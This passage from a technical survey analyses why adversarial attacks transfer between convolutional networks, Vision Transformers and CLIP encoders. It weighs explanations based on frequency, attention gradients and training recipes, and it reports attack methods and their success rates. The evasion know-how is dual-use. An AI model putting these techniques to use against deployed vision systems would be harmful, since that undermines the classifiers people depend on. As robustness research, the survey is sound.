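1. **Overall design.** In a comparison of 69 models, those of the same general type and with a similar first layer tended to share weaknesses.
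2. **Gradients through attention.** Dropping part of a Vision Transformer's gradient makes attacks transfer better, but to other transformers as well as to convolutional networks.
3. **Frequency.** Convolutional networks rely more on fine detail and transformers on broader patterns, but the few tests of whether this governs transfer mostly went against it.
4. **Shared attributions.** An attack built on this idea works well, though probably for a different reason.
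5. **Gradient noise.** The one direct measurement has little bearing on transfer.

### Fine detail and broad patterns

An image can be described mathematically as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad patterns, such as the shading of a sky, and high frequencies for fine detail, such as fur.

According to the frequency explanation, convolution tends to amplify rapid changes between pixels, while self-attention, which mixes tokens in a weighted average, tends to smooth them out. For example, if a perturbation alternates between +1 and −1 along a row of pixels, a convolutional filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 responds with values of 4 and −4, while an average over the row gives 0. If the perturbation instead adds 1 to every pixel, the filter gives 0 and the average gives 1. If this explanation is right, PGD on a ResNet would use much of its perturbation budget on fine noise that a Vision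 Transformer smooths away.

A Vision Transformer's first layer is a learned map of all 768 numbers in a patch, so the architecture would let it pick up fine detail inside the patch if doing so reduced the training loss.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by filtering finished PGD perturbations:

$$x_{freq}=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{pgd}-x_0)\odot M_f\big)+x_0$$

Vision Transformers were less sensitive than convolutional networks to the high-frequency part of the perturbation. The test used the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to split the perturbation into frequencies, kept only the high or only the low ones with a mask $M_f$, and converted the result back into pixels with the inverse transform.

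Hybrid models fitted the pattern. One that puts ResNet-50 layers in front of ViT-B/16's transformer was less robust than the plain ViT-B/16, despite having the same pre-training data. Another, T2T-ViT, merges neighbouring tokens in its early layers. Adding ten transformer blocks to it raised robust accuracy from 12.9% to 20.8%, but the larger version also has about three times as many parameters.

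The filtering test is flawed because it filters perturbations that PGD has already chosen. If PGD on a ResNet produces mostly fine noise, a low-pass filter removes most of it, and the models then receive different amounts of noise in each frequency band.

### Attacking pixels, magnitude and phase

Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) avoided this problem in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* by computing attacks on the frequencies directly. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Edges appear where the peaks of many waves line up, so phase carries much of the information about shape. With $M$ for the magnitudes and $\phi$ for the phases, the attacked image is

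$$X'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{(M\odot\delta_{mag})\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{phase})}\big\}+\delta_{pixel}.$$

$\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. Each attack changes only one of the three $\delta$ terms and searches for the smallest overall change that fools the model. Kim and colleagues had full access to the models and compared attacks that damaged the image equally.

Changing pixels worked best against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and changing phase worked best against the Vision Transformers and Swin. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in magnitude or phase. When the changes were very small, averaging below roughly one unit out of 255 per pixel value, the plain Vision Transformers were no longer more vulnerable than the ResNets to magnitude or phase changes.

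Phase attacks on ResNet-50 mostly changed high frequencies, while those on the transformers mostly changed low ones. Limiting the attack to the highest frequencies made it more effective on ResNet-50 and least effective on ViT-B/16. The ResNet-50 result shows a weakness in the search, because the unrestricted attack could have made the same changes and done at least as well.

In a test without any attack, Kim and colleagues combined the Fourier magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B/16 gave the label of the photograph that supplied the phases 33.92% of the time, and ResNet-50 did so 2.04% of the time. Almost no images got the label of the photograph that supplied the magnitudes. In a second test, ViT-B/16 kept 85.6% accuracy after a 90% cut in all magnitudes, but this result is less informative than it looks because cutting every magnitude equally only makes the picture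 darker.

Low frequencies may be only part of the reason that phase attacks work on transformers. Kim and colleagues interpolated linearly between the original image and the attacked one and tracked the features in the layer before the output. The features of ViT-B/16 and Swin-B changed direction sharply on the way to a pixel-attacked image but moved steadily on the way to a phase-attacked one, which would make the phase attack easier to control.

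*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) attributes the damage from adversarial attacks to middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks, and to low and middle frequencies in Vision Transformers. Both ranges include middle frequencies, which could be why some perturbations affect both architectures. De Rosa and colleagues found a similar split in detectors of generated images.

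These results make it fairly clear that the two families rely on different frequencies. They don't show that this difference limits transfer, because Kim and colleagues tested only white-box attacks. Architecture alone also doesn't determine frequency preference, since a DeiT distilled from a convolutional teacher reacted more like a ResNet than the same design trained without the teacher did.

### Changing the frequency preference

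A stronger test is to change a model's frequency preference and see whether transfer changes with it. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) did this with CLIP's ResNet encoders in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. They replaced the activation function, which normally has a sharp corner at zero, with a smoother version, then fine-tuned the encoders on CIFAR-10.

Each model's preference for broad patterns was measured by blending one image into another in a single frequency band and recording how much the logit moved. Sensitivity to low frequencies was then divided by sensitivity to high ones, so a higher ratio means a stronger preference for broad patterns. The ratio was 3.18 for CLIP's ViT-B/16, 1.59 for its ResNet-50 and 0.57 for its ResNet-101. This order fits the frequency explanation, but the two ResNets differ by a factor of almost three, while the ResNet-50 and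 the Vision Transformer differ by a factor of two.

The transfer tests used PGD with a budget of about 8/255 and 5,000 adversarial examples. Lower accuracy means better transfer:

| Source encoder | Source's ratio | Victim encoder | Victim's ratio | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.59 | ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 55.30% |
| ResNet-50, smoothed | 2.39 | ResNet-101 | 0.57 | 53.54% |
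| ResNet-101, standard | 0.57 | ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 53.85% |
| ResNet-101, smoothed | 0.85 | ResNet-50 | 1.59 | 52.75% |

Smoothing moved the ResNet-50's ratio halfway to the Vision Transformer's but changed the victim's accuracy by less than two points. It also made the ResNet-50's frequency preference less like the ResNet-101's. If the explanation were right, the attacks should have transferred less well, but they transferred slightly better.

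White-box results also seem to contradict the explanation. Accuracy under PGD fell from 41.21% to 26.59% when Chang and colleagues smoothed the ResNet-50, although a preference for low frequencies is supposed to make a model more robust. This evidence is weak, however. The attacks were not at full strength, since the plain iterative attack left the standard ResNet-50 with 88.29% accuracy at the same budget, and smoother activations may simply have made the gradient easier for PGD to follow. A more serious limit is that the study did not test transfer between a ResNet and a Vision Transformer.

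*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared several existing attack methods, using four transformers to compute the attacks. One method, the translation-invariant attack, blurs the gradient before each step, which removes fine detail. The experiment had a different purpose, but it bears on whether transformers respond mainly to broad patterns. If they do, blurring should strengthen attacks on them and weaken attacks on convolutional networks.

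Blurring the gradient lowered the plain iterative attack's average success rate from 26.2% to 20.9% across eight transformer victims, but raised it from 14.2% to 20.8% across four convolutional victims. The rate fell for every transformer and rose for every convolutional network, the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts. Wei and colleagues instead attribute the result to convolutional networks responding more consistently than transformers when an image shifts by a few pixels. The experiment isn't a clean test of frequency, because the attack takes the sign of the blurred gradient, which restores some sharp edges.

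### How gradients pass through self-attention

The main experiment in the same paper concerns attention. In each self-attention head, a matrix $A$ holds the weights that determine how much every token takes from every other token. With $Z$ for the incoming tokens,

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{ZW^Q(ZW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad Z'=A\,(ZW^V).$$

$W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ are learned, and $D_h$ is the dimension of the head's vectors. The tokens $Z$ affect the output $Z'$ through both the values, $ZW^V$, and the weights that mix them, $A$. The gradient is the sum of these two effects.

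The gradient through the values and the gradient through the weights can have opposite signs. Suppose an output is a weighted average of the values 3 and 1, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so it equals 2.4. Raising the first value by a small amount $d$ adds $0.7d$ to the output. If the same change also lowers the first weight by $0.42d$ and raises the second to match, that shift subtracts $0.84d$. The total effect is $-0.14d$, so the full gradient is negative even though the gradient through the values alone is positive. In another model, where the weights shift by less than $0.35d$, the same change would still raise the output.

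Wei and colleagues' Pay No Attention attack leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats the attention weights $A$ as constant in the backward pass, so gradients flow only through the values. Their second change, PatchOut, updates a random 130 of the 196 patches in each iteration, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact combination of patches. A third change rewards a larger overall perturbation within the same budget.

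With ViT-B/16 as the source, a budget of 16/255, ten iterations and 2,000 images, average success rates in per cent were:

| Change to the plain iterative attack | Other transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97 | 10.63 |
| PatchOut | 34.92 | 12.55 |
| Larger overall perturbation | 37.79 | 16.55 |
| Pay No Attention | 42.47 | 18.75 |
| All three | 59.15 | 36.23 |

A further test makes it more likely that attention gradients cause part of the problem. Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention layers into three groups and tried all eight ways of keeping or dropping each group's attention gradients. The attacks succeeded less often on other transformers as they kept more of these gradients.

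Attention gradients do not explain the gap between architectures. Dropping them multiplied the success rate by about 1.6 on other transformers and 1.8 on convolutional networks. If these gradients captured something that transformers share and convolutional networks lack, dropping them should have hurt transfer between transformers, or at least helped it far less than transfer to convolutional networks. They seem to fit the perturbation to the particular ViT-B/16 the attacker used.

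An improvement in transfer also doesn't prove the proposed cause. Rewarding a larger perturbation, which doesn't involve attention, achieved more than two thirds of Pay No Attention's improvement on both kinds of victim. In a separate test of attacks from the same ViT-B/16, ordinary MI-FGSM averaged 35.63% on the convolutional networks, almost as much as all three changes together.

### Using every layer of the transformer

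Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, found another reason why attacks from transformers can be weak. An ordinary attack uses only the model's prediction from the last layer's class token. But every layer has a class token, and the attacker can feed each one to the same classification head. This turns a 12-layer transformer into 12 classifiers, called a self-ensemble, and the attack tries to fool all of them at once.

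In the DeiT models the researchers used, classifiers from the first six layers had almost no accuracy because the head had been trained only on the last layer's class token. To fix this, they added a small module after each layer, an approach they call token refinement. One part of the module adjusts the class token. The other arranges the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, passes them through a ResNet-style convolutional block, and averages the result. They trained only these modules, for one pass over ImageNet, and kept the original transformer fixed.

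The tests used 5,000 images and a budget of 16/255. With DeiT-B, an 86-million-parameter transformer, as the source, success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | ViT-L | T2T-ViT-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 44.66 | 52.14 | 57.48 | 54.40 |
| MI-FGSM, self-ensemble | 54.30 | 63.32 | 70.42 | 61.84 |
| MI-FGSM, self-ensemble and refinement | 70.18 | 79.12 | 81.28 | 69.60 |
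| DIM | 59.14 | 64.44 | 61.38 | 69.54 |
| DIM, self-ensemble | 78.36 | 83.70 | 79.06 | 85.10 |
| DIM, self-ensemble and refinement | 84.92 | 89.24 | 78.90 | 84.00 |

Naseer and colleagues conclude that transformers seemed to be poor sources only because the attacks were weak. Results for different model sizes support this. With ordinary MI-FGSM, examples made on a DeiT with 5 million parameters fooled ResNet-152 slightly more often than examples made on DeiT-B (45.56% against 44.66%), although DeiT-B is the better classifier. With both changes, the rates rose to 54.02% for the smaller model and 70.18% for DeiT-B. The larger model evidently had useful features that the ordinary attack did not exploit.

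Token refinement complicates the comparison because it adds trained convolutional blocks to the source. Under DIM, refinement raised the transfer rate by 5 to 7 points on the two convolutional networks in the table and slightly lowered it on the two transformers, as would be expected if the source had become more like a convolutional network. But refinement helped on all four victims under MI-FGSM, so this can't be the only effect. Repeating the test with a refinement module that has no convolution would separate this effect from any others. The self-ensemble alone adds no convolution, and it improved transfer to both families by similar amounts.

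### Gradient noise

If a source model's gradient is noisy, much of the perturbation will follow the noise and transfer poorly. Self-attention might add noise to the gradient because every patch can affect every other patch.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, measured the variation of input gradients on CIFAR-10. For each batch of images, they averaged the size of the gradient. They then divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean:

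$$RV=\frac{\mathrm{std}_b\big(g^{(b)}\big)}{\mathrm{mean}_b\big(g^{(b)}\big)}$$

The measured value was 0.345 for ViT-B/16, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18. The measurement was used to explain why adversarial training worked less well on the Vision Transformer.

RV does not measure the kind of noise that matters for transfer. If the gradients in one batch doubled in size, RV would change, but PGD and MI-FGSM would take exactly the same steps. Transfer depends on whether the gradient's direction is stable, which Jiang and Chen measured on resized copies of an image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues report a more relevant result, that the direction to which the output is most sensitive was less stable in the Vision Transformer, but they did not link it to transfer.

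Mahmood and colleagues found that, with basic attacks, Vision Transformers were better sources than convolutional networks, which also contradicts the noisy-gradient explanation. A transfer attack uses the source's gradient and never the victim's, so noisy gradients should make transformers poor sources. The noise might still make a transformer's attacks weaker than they could be, which would fit the results of Pay No Attention. Testing this would require measuring directional noise in many source models and checking whether averaging helps the noisiest ones most.

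The 2026 paper's transfer tests do not help identify which architectural differences explain the gaps. Attacks computed on adversarially trained ResNet-18s left both DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 with between 90% and 95% accuracy. Both target models had also been adversarially trained, so the attacks transferred little.

### Similar attributions

An attribution method estimates how much each pixel contributed to a model's output. The plain gradient can give misleading estimates. Suppose a score rises from 0 with a pixel's brightness at a slope of 2 until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the pixel accounts for the whole score.

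Integrated gradients solve this by following the image from a baseline $b$, usually solid black, to its actual values:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(b+\xi(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\xi$$

In the example, the slope averages 1.25 between 0 and 0.8. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1, the pixel's full contribution.

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, observed that different models have similar integrated gradients for the same picture, with high values on the main object. Their attack, MIG, puts integrated gradients in place of the ordinary gradient in MI-FGSM. It approximates the integral with 20 gradients per iteration. Average success rates in per cent at 16/255 were:

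| Source | Victims | MI-FGSM | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | Three convolutional networks | 48.94 | 87.05 |
| Inception-v4 | Five transformers | 26.90 | 62.98 |
| DeiT-B | Three convolutional networks | 51.12 | 81.24 |
| DeiT-B | Five transformers | 67.96 | 89.88 |

The integrated gradients account for much of this. In a smaller test of transfer from Inception-v4 to ViT-L, Ma and colleagues replaced them with ordinary gradients but kept the iterations and momentum, and the attack success rate fell from 50.25% to 16.79%.

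The explanation given for the improvement is less convincing. It emphasises implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same integrated gradients, however differently they are built. But two such networks also have the same ordinary gradients, so this property can't explain why integrated gradients work better.

Averaging is a simpler explanation. When the baseline is black, every point on the path is a darker copy of the photograph. The factor $x_i-b_i$ is never negative, so multiplying by it does not flip the sign of the averaged gradient, and the attack's steps depend mostly on that sign. MIG is therefore close to MI-FGSM with the gradient averaged over 20 darkened copies, much like the input-transformation attacks that transfer well from a ResNet-50. MIG doesn't just duplicate those attacks, since adding it to three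 of them raised their success rates by about 5 to 23 points, but the combined attacks also computed many more gradients.

Ma and colleagues used example pictures to show that attributions are similar but did not measure the similarity across models. A direct test would measure how closely the attribution maps agree for many pairs of models and check whether the pairs that agree most also have the highest transfer rates. Comparing MIG with an attack that averages 20 gradients in some other way would show how much the attributions add.

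The gap between families also persisted with MIG, the better attack. From Inception-v4, the average success rate was 22 points higher on convolutional networks than on transformers with MI-FGSM, and 24 points higher with MIG. Using two sources from the same family did not remove the gap either. A pair of convolutional networks fooled convolutional victims 91.6% of the time and transformers 68.2%, while a pair of transformers fooled convolutional victims 84.0% of the time and transformers 95.4%. Pairing one source from each family gave success rates of at least 90% on both.

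### Transfer as a measure of similarity

The explanations so far start from a suspected cause. Hwang, Han and colleagues, in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2024), started from transfer itself. They measured it between many models and then looked for the design choices that best predicted it. Their similarity score for models $A$ and $B$ is

$$SAT(A,B)=\log\left[\max\left\{\varepsilon_s,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[A(x_B)\neq y]+\mathbf{1}[B(x_A)\neq y]\Big)\right\}\right].$$

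$X_{AB}$ is the set of images that both models label correctly, $x_A$ is the adversarial example computed on $A$, and $\varepsilon_s$ is a small number that prevents a logarithm of zero. Suppose $X_{AB}$ contains 1,000 images. If attacks from $A$ fool $B$ on 100 of them and attacks from $B$ fool $A$ on 300, the average transfer rate is 20% and the score is $\log 20$, or about 3.0. Rates of 20% in both directions would give the same score, so the measure can't explain why attacks from Vision Transformers to ResNets work better than the reverse.

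Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet models using PGD with 50 iterations at 8/255 on 5,000 images. To make the comparison fairer, they chose models with accuracies between 79% and 83% and left out any that used extra training data, distillation or an unusual image size. These criteria also exclude CLIP.

One study described each model by 13 components, such as its activation function and type of normalisation. A regression model was then trained to predict the similarity of two models from the components on which they differed. Each component's importance was measured by how much worse the predictions became when its values were shuffled. The general type of network (convolutional, transformer or MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention) mattered most, followed by the first layer, the input resolution, normalisation and whether the network shrinks its feature maps in stages.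 The type of convolution, such as depth-wise or grouped, mattered little.

This ranking is correlational, and many of the components nearly always appear together. Transformers, for example, usually cut the image into patches and use layer normalisation and GELU activations. A regression on 69 existing models can't cleanly separate the effects of these components.

The study also computed similarity scores using PGD restricted to low frequencies, and these correlated highly with the scores from ordinary PGD. If a mismatch in frequency were the main barrier between architectures, this restriction should have changed which pairs looked similar. Transfer rates could still have risen or fallen for all pairs, since a high correlation doesn't rule that out.

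How large is the effect of architecture? Hwang and colleagues also trained the same architecture several times in different ways. Converting their average scores back into approximate transfer rates gives:

| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 69% | 67% |
| Optimiser settings | 57% | 68% |
| Training method | 26% | 31% |

Across all 69 architectures, the corresponding rate is about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture separate models more than differences in training do. But the 69 models also differ in how their developers trained them, so the fall to 15% combines both effects. Changing only the training method cut the rate for ResNet-50 from 69% to 26%. But some of those methods were unusual, such as training without labels, and training probably varies less among the 69 models. The figures therefore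 support an effect of architecture, but they don't show that it is larger than the effect of training.

### What hybrids reveal

Swin, Visformer and ConvNeXt each combine features of both families, so they can separate explanations that give the same prediction for a ResNet and a plain Vision Transformer. Hwang and colleagues sorted their 69 models into ten clusters by similarity. Some of the most useful cases are:

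| Model | Self-attention | First layer | In the same cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | Overlapping 7×7 filters | ResNet-101, Xception-65 |
| ConvNeXt-T | No | Separate 4×4 patches | Swin-T, Twins |
| Swin-T | Yes, within windows | Separate 4×4 patches | ConvNeXt-T, Twins |
| Visformer-S | Yes, in later layers | Convolution | PiT-S, XCiT |
| DeiT-S | Yes | Separate 16×16 patches | ViT-S, gMLP-S |
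| gMLP-S | No | Separate 16×16 patches | DeiT-S, ViT-S |

(Twins and XCiT are transformers, and gMLP mixes patches without convolution or attention.)

Self-attention does not determine which cluster a model belongs to. ConvNeXt-T has none, but its weaknesses resemble those of Swin-T more than those of ResNet-50. gMLP-S also lacks self-attention, yet it clusters with DeiT-S. The first layer correctly predicts both groupings, as do the normalisation and activation functions that these models share. For Visformer-S, the broader category is a better predictor than the first layer, since the model begins with convolutions but clusters with transformers.

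The clusters are too mixed to show which architectural differences explain the gaps. A ViT-B with 32-pixel patches fell into a group with RegNetX and other convolutional networks, although it has both attention and a patch-based first layer. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, and a different number could split or merge some groups.

ConvNeXt is a problem for the simplest version of the frequency explanation. If convolution itself made a network depend on fine detail, and this dependence governed transfer, ConvNeXt should be closest to the ResNets. Its patches and large filters might instead have given it a transformer-like preference for broad patterns. Kim and colleagues' phase attack would be a good test of this, but they tried it on Swin and not on ConvNeXt. Like the plain Vision Transformers, Swin was most vulnerable to changes in phase, and these changes fooled it more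 easily than they fooled the plain models.

Attacks crafted on a ResNet-50 fool some hybrid models about as often as they fool convolutional networks, but fool others much less often, so hybrids do not behave as a single intermediate type when they are the targets.

A more decisive experiment would start with a ResNet and replace its first layer, normalisation, activation and convolutions one at a time, training every version the same way. "A ConvNet for the 2020s" made similar replacements to develop ConvNeXt, but it aimed to improve accuracy and also used a training recipe close to Swin's. ConvNeXt's resemblance to Swin could therefore come from the patches, the smaller components or the recipe.

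## How much of the gap comes from training rather than architecture?

Training explains much of the gap, but no experiment has separated its effect from that of architecture for all three kinds of classifier. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) made the closest-matched comparison of a ResNet and a transformer in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* Their transformer led a ResNet-50 of similar size by nine points under white-box attack, but the lead disappeared when they swapped one small component of the ResNet. In the transfer tests of *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially training the convolutional source models halved the gap between convolutional victims and a Vision Transformer. Architecture also has an effect. When two CLIP models were trained on the same captions but with different image encoders, attacks on one rarely fooled the other if the changes to the image were small.

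### What changes along with the architecture

Off-the-shelf versions of the three classifiers differ in almost everything at once. The sizes in this table come from Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1.2 million | 14 million | 400 million |
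| Labels | 1,000 classes | About 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | Captions |
| Objective | Predict the class | Predict the class | Match images with captions |
| Parameters | 26 million | 88 million | 151 million, with the text encoder |

Training recipes also differ in augmentation, the random alteration of training images. Transformer recipes often use three strong kinds: RandAug, which applies random distortions; MixUp, which blends two photographs; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another. The standard ResNet recipe that Bai and colleagues followed uses none of them. Some Vision Transformers also take 384- or 512-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones.

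The target model's size alone can change the transfer rate several-fold. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) computed PGD attacks on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The attacks fooled the small Vision Transformer (ViT-S) on 3.8% of images, ViT-B on 2.3% and ViT-L on 1.0%. All three have the same basic design, so a study that compares a ResNet-50 with a ViT-L partly measures the effect of size.

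### A ResNet and a transformer with matched training

Bai and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 (25 million parameters) with DeiT-S, a small vision transformer (22 million). They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes over the data, and the two were almost equally accurate, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

Without adversarial training, the transformer was slightly more robust than the ResNet, but the difference was visible only at a tiny attack budget. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet 17.8%. At 4/255, both fell to zero. Shao and colleagues had found a 43-point gap between transformers and convolutional networks at very small budgets, but their models differed in size and training.

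Bai and colleagues then adversarially trained both models at 4/255. Accuracy in per cent, with attacks at the same budget, was:

| Model | Activation function | No attack | PGD, 100 iterations | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Swapping ReLU, the usual activation function in ResNets, for GELU, the usual one in transformers, closed the whole gap. An activation function is a simple operation that a network applies to each number between layers. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1, while GELU's slope changes gradually. Adversarial training uses gradients to find its training examples, and the jump in ReLU's slope makes those gradients less useful.

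Bai and colleagues describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the architecture. The swap therefore shows that the transformer's lead didn't depend on attention, but not that the lead came from training.

A second result is better evidence about training. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's optimiser and without the strong augmentation, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9%, slightly below that of the ReLU ResNet. The drop was as large as the original gap between the two models.

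However, training both architectures with exactly the same recipe is difficult. The ResNet's adversarial training collapsed with AdamW, the transformer's optimiser. With its own recipe, DeiT-S reached only about 4% robust accuracy until Bai and colleagues introduced its augmentation gradually over the first ten passes. The models in the table therefore had the same data, attack budget and number of passes, but different optimisers and augmentation.

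*Defense That Attacks* adds a comparison of two similarly sized models, a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer, both adversarially trained at 2/255. Under PGD at 2/255, the transformer kept 36.0% accuracy and the ResNet-50 kept 31.5%, but at 4/255 both kept 13.2%. Whether the transformer has an advantage therefore again depends on the perturbation budget. The transformer was also more accurate on unaltered images (67.8% against 60.6%).

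Augmentation made an even larger difference to an attack that covers part of the image with textured patches. The attack changes up to 10% of the image, and Bai and colleagues ran it on models without adversarial training:

| Model | Augmentation | Accuracy under the patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug and CutMix | 52.4% |
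| ResNet-50 | RandAug, MixUp and CutMix | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | RandAug, MixUp and CutMix | 47.7% |

With the same augmentation, the 28-point gap between the two models shrank to 0.9 points, with the ResNet ahead. This is likely because CutMix trains a model on photographs that contain patches from other images. CutMix probably doesn't help against every patch attack, though. DeiT recipes normally include it, but a small DeiT did worse than a ResNet-50 against Joshi and colleagues' gradient-based patches.

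Even with matched training, the transformer kept one advantage, higher accuracy on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, DeiT-S scored 12.2%, while the ResNet-50 scored 3.2% with its usual recipe and 6.3% with the best recipe Bai and colleagues found. Training the ResNet to imitate DeiT-S's outputs raised its score to only 5.2%, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet still reached 10.9%. DeiT-S also led on corrupted photographs and on photographs with their textures replaced. Self-attention does seem to help with unusual images, but handling them is a different ability from resisting an attacker, who looks for the worst possible change.

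### One training method, two CLIP encoders

Bai and colleagues did not test transfer. OpenAI trained CLIP's ResNet and Vision Transformer encoders on the same captioned images with the same objective, so the two encoders offer a useful comparison for transfer.

In *On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks made on each version against the other. (Zhao, Liu and Larson's paper on targeted attacks has a similar title.) The task is retrieval rather than classification. CLIP has to pick a matching caption for a photograph from 5,000 captions. An attack succeeds if the top-ranked caption was correct before the attack and is wrong after it.

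The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 2/255 over ten iterations, replace one word of the caption, or do both. Success rates in per cent on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, were:

| What the attacker changes | ViT, white-box | ViT to ResNet | ResNet, white-box | ResNet to ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 69.57 | 5.75 | 84.16 | 0.74 |
| One word only | 28.34 | 30.40 | 30.40 | 27.12 |
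| Both, separately | 78.65 | 30.91 | 91.70 | 27.98 |
| Both, together (SGA) | 99.14 | 38.44 | 99.36 | 31.53 |

About a third of the attacks in the bottom row transfer between the encoders, but most of that success comes from the changed word rather than the adversarial image. Replacing a word worked about as well on the other model as on the one used to choose the word, presumably because a caption missing an important word matches the photograph less well whichever encoder processes it.

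Adding a separately computed image perturbation to the changed word raised the transfer rate by only 0.5 points in one direction and 0.9 in the other. SGA, which alternates between attacking the text and attacking the image, added 8.0 and 4.4 points. Some of that gain may come from the text, since SGA uses the altered image to choose its final word. Ren and colleagues' own attack transferred 55.56% and 50.60% of the time, but it also selects words differently, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the image perturbation.

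The top row is the better measure of image transfer. With full access, PGD fooled the Vision Transformer about 70% of the time and the ResNet about 84%, but perturbations made for one encoder fooled the other less than 6% of the time. Training both encoders the same way on the same data was not enough to make these small perturbations transfer.

A different training method didn't make transfer worse. Image-only attacks computed on ALBEF, a model that combines image and text features in shared layers, fooled CLIP's ResNet 9.96% of the time and its Vision Transformer 8.34% of the time. Both rates are higher than those between the two CLIP encoders.

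As with ordinary classifiers, attacks from the Vision Transformer transferred better than attacks from the ResNet. On MSCOCO, a larger set, the image-only rates were 9.11% for the Vision Transformer and 5.57% for the ResNet. These rates come from a basic attack at an eighth of the usual 16/255 budget, so they aren't an upper limit on transfer between CLIP encoders. X-Transfer did far better with a budget of 12/255 and many source encoders.

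### One architecture, trained twice

The reverse experiment keeps the architecture and changes the training. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa took 36 architectures in their standard form and adversarially trained a second version of each at 2/255. They used a low-compute method called free adversarial training, which trains on each batch of images four times in a row and updates both the model's weights and the perturbation with a single backward pass each time.

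Testing all 72 models against one another would have taken too long, so Awad and colleagues measured transfer from four small source architectures (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) to eight larger victims, seven convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. They computed untargeted attacks with MIG at 16/255 on 2,000 ImageNet images.

Standard victims kept 32.88% accuracy when the source was a standard model and 26.58% when it was adversarially trained. That average hides large differences between directions. Grouping the individual results by family gives these accuracies in per cent, where lower means better transfer:

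| Direction | Standard victim, standard source | Standard victim, adversarially trained source | Adversarially trained victim, standard source | Adversarially trained victim, adversarially trained source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 27.3 | 22.2 | 46.7 | 9.0 |
| Convolutional to ViT | 52.4 | 34.7 | 54.9 | 19.3 |
| ViT to convolutional | 41.1 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 23.8 |
| ViT to ViT | 33.9 | 39.5 | 48.3 | 6.9 |

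(The paper's text gives 11.95% for the bottom right entry, but its full results list 6.90%, which also fits the paper's overall average.)

Adversarially training the source model improved transfer most where transfer was poorest. ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack was 25 points higher than the convolutional victims' when the attacks came from standard convolutional sources, but only 12.5 points higher when those sources were adversarially trained. ViT-B/16 is also more accurate before any attack (83.8% against an average of 77.5%), but this doesn't explain the change, because its lead also fell by about half, from 27 points to 13, when measured as a share of original accuracy.

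At least half of the apparent difficulty in transferring attacks from convolutional source models to this Vision Transformer therefore came from how the source models were trained. Using slightly robust source models had a similar effect on targeted attacks.

Architecture mattered more in other parts of the table. Standard convolutional victims kept about 12 to 14 points more accuracy when the source was a Vision Transformer rather than a convolutional network, however the source was trained. Adversarially training the source lowered these victims' accuracy by only 5 to 7 points. Among adversarially trained victims, the source's training had the larger effect, but attacks still worked best between models of the same family.

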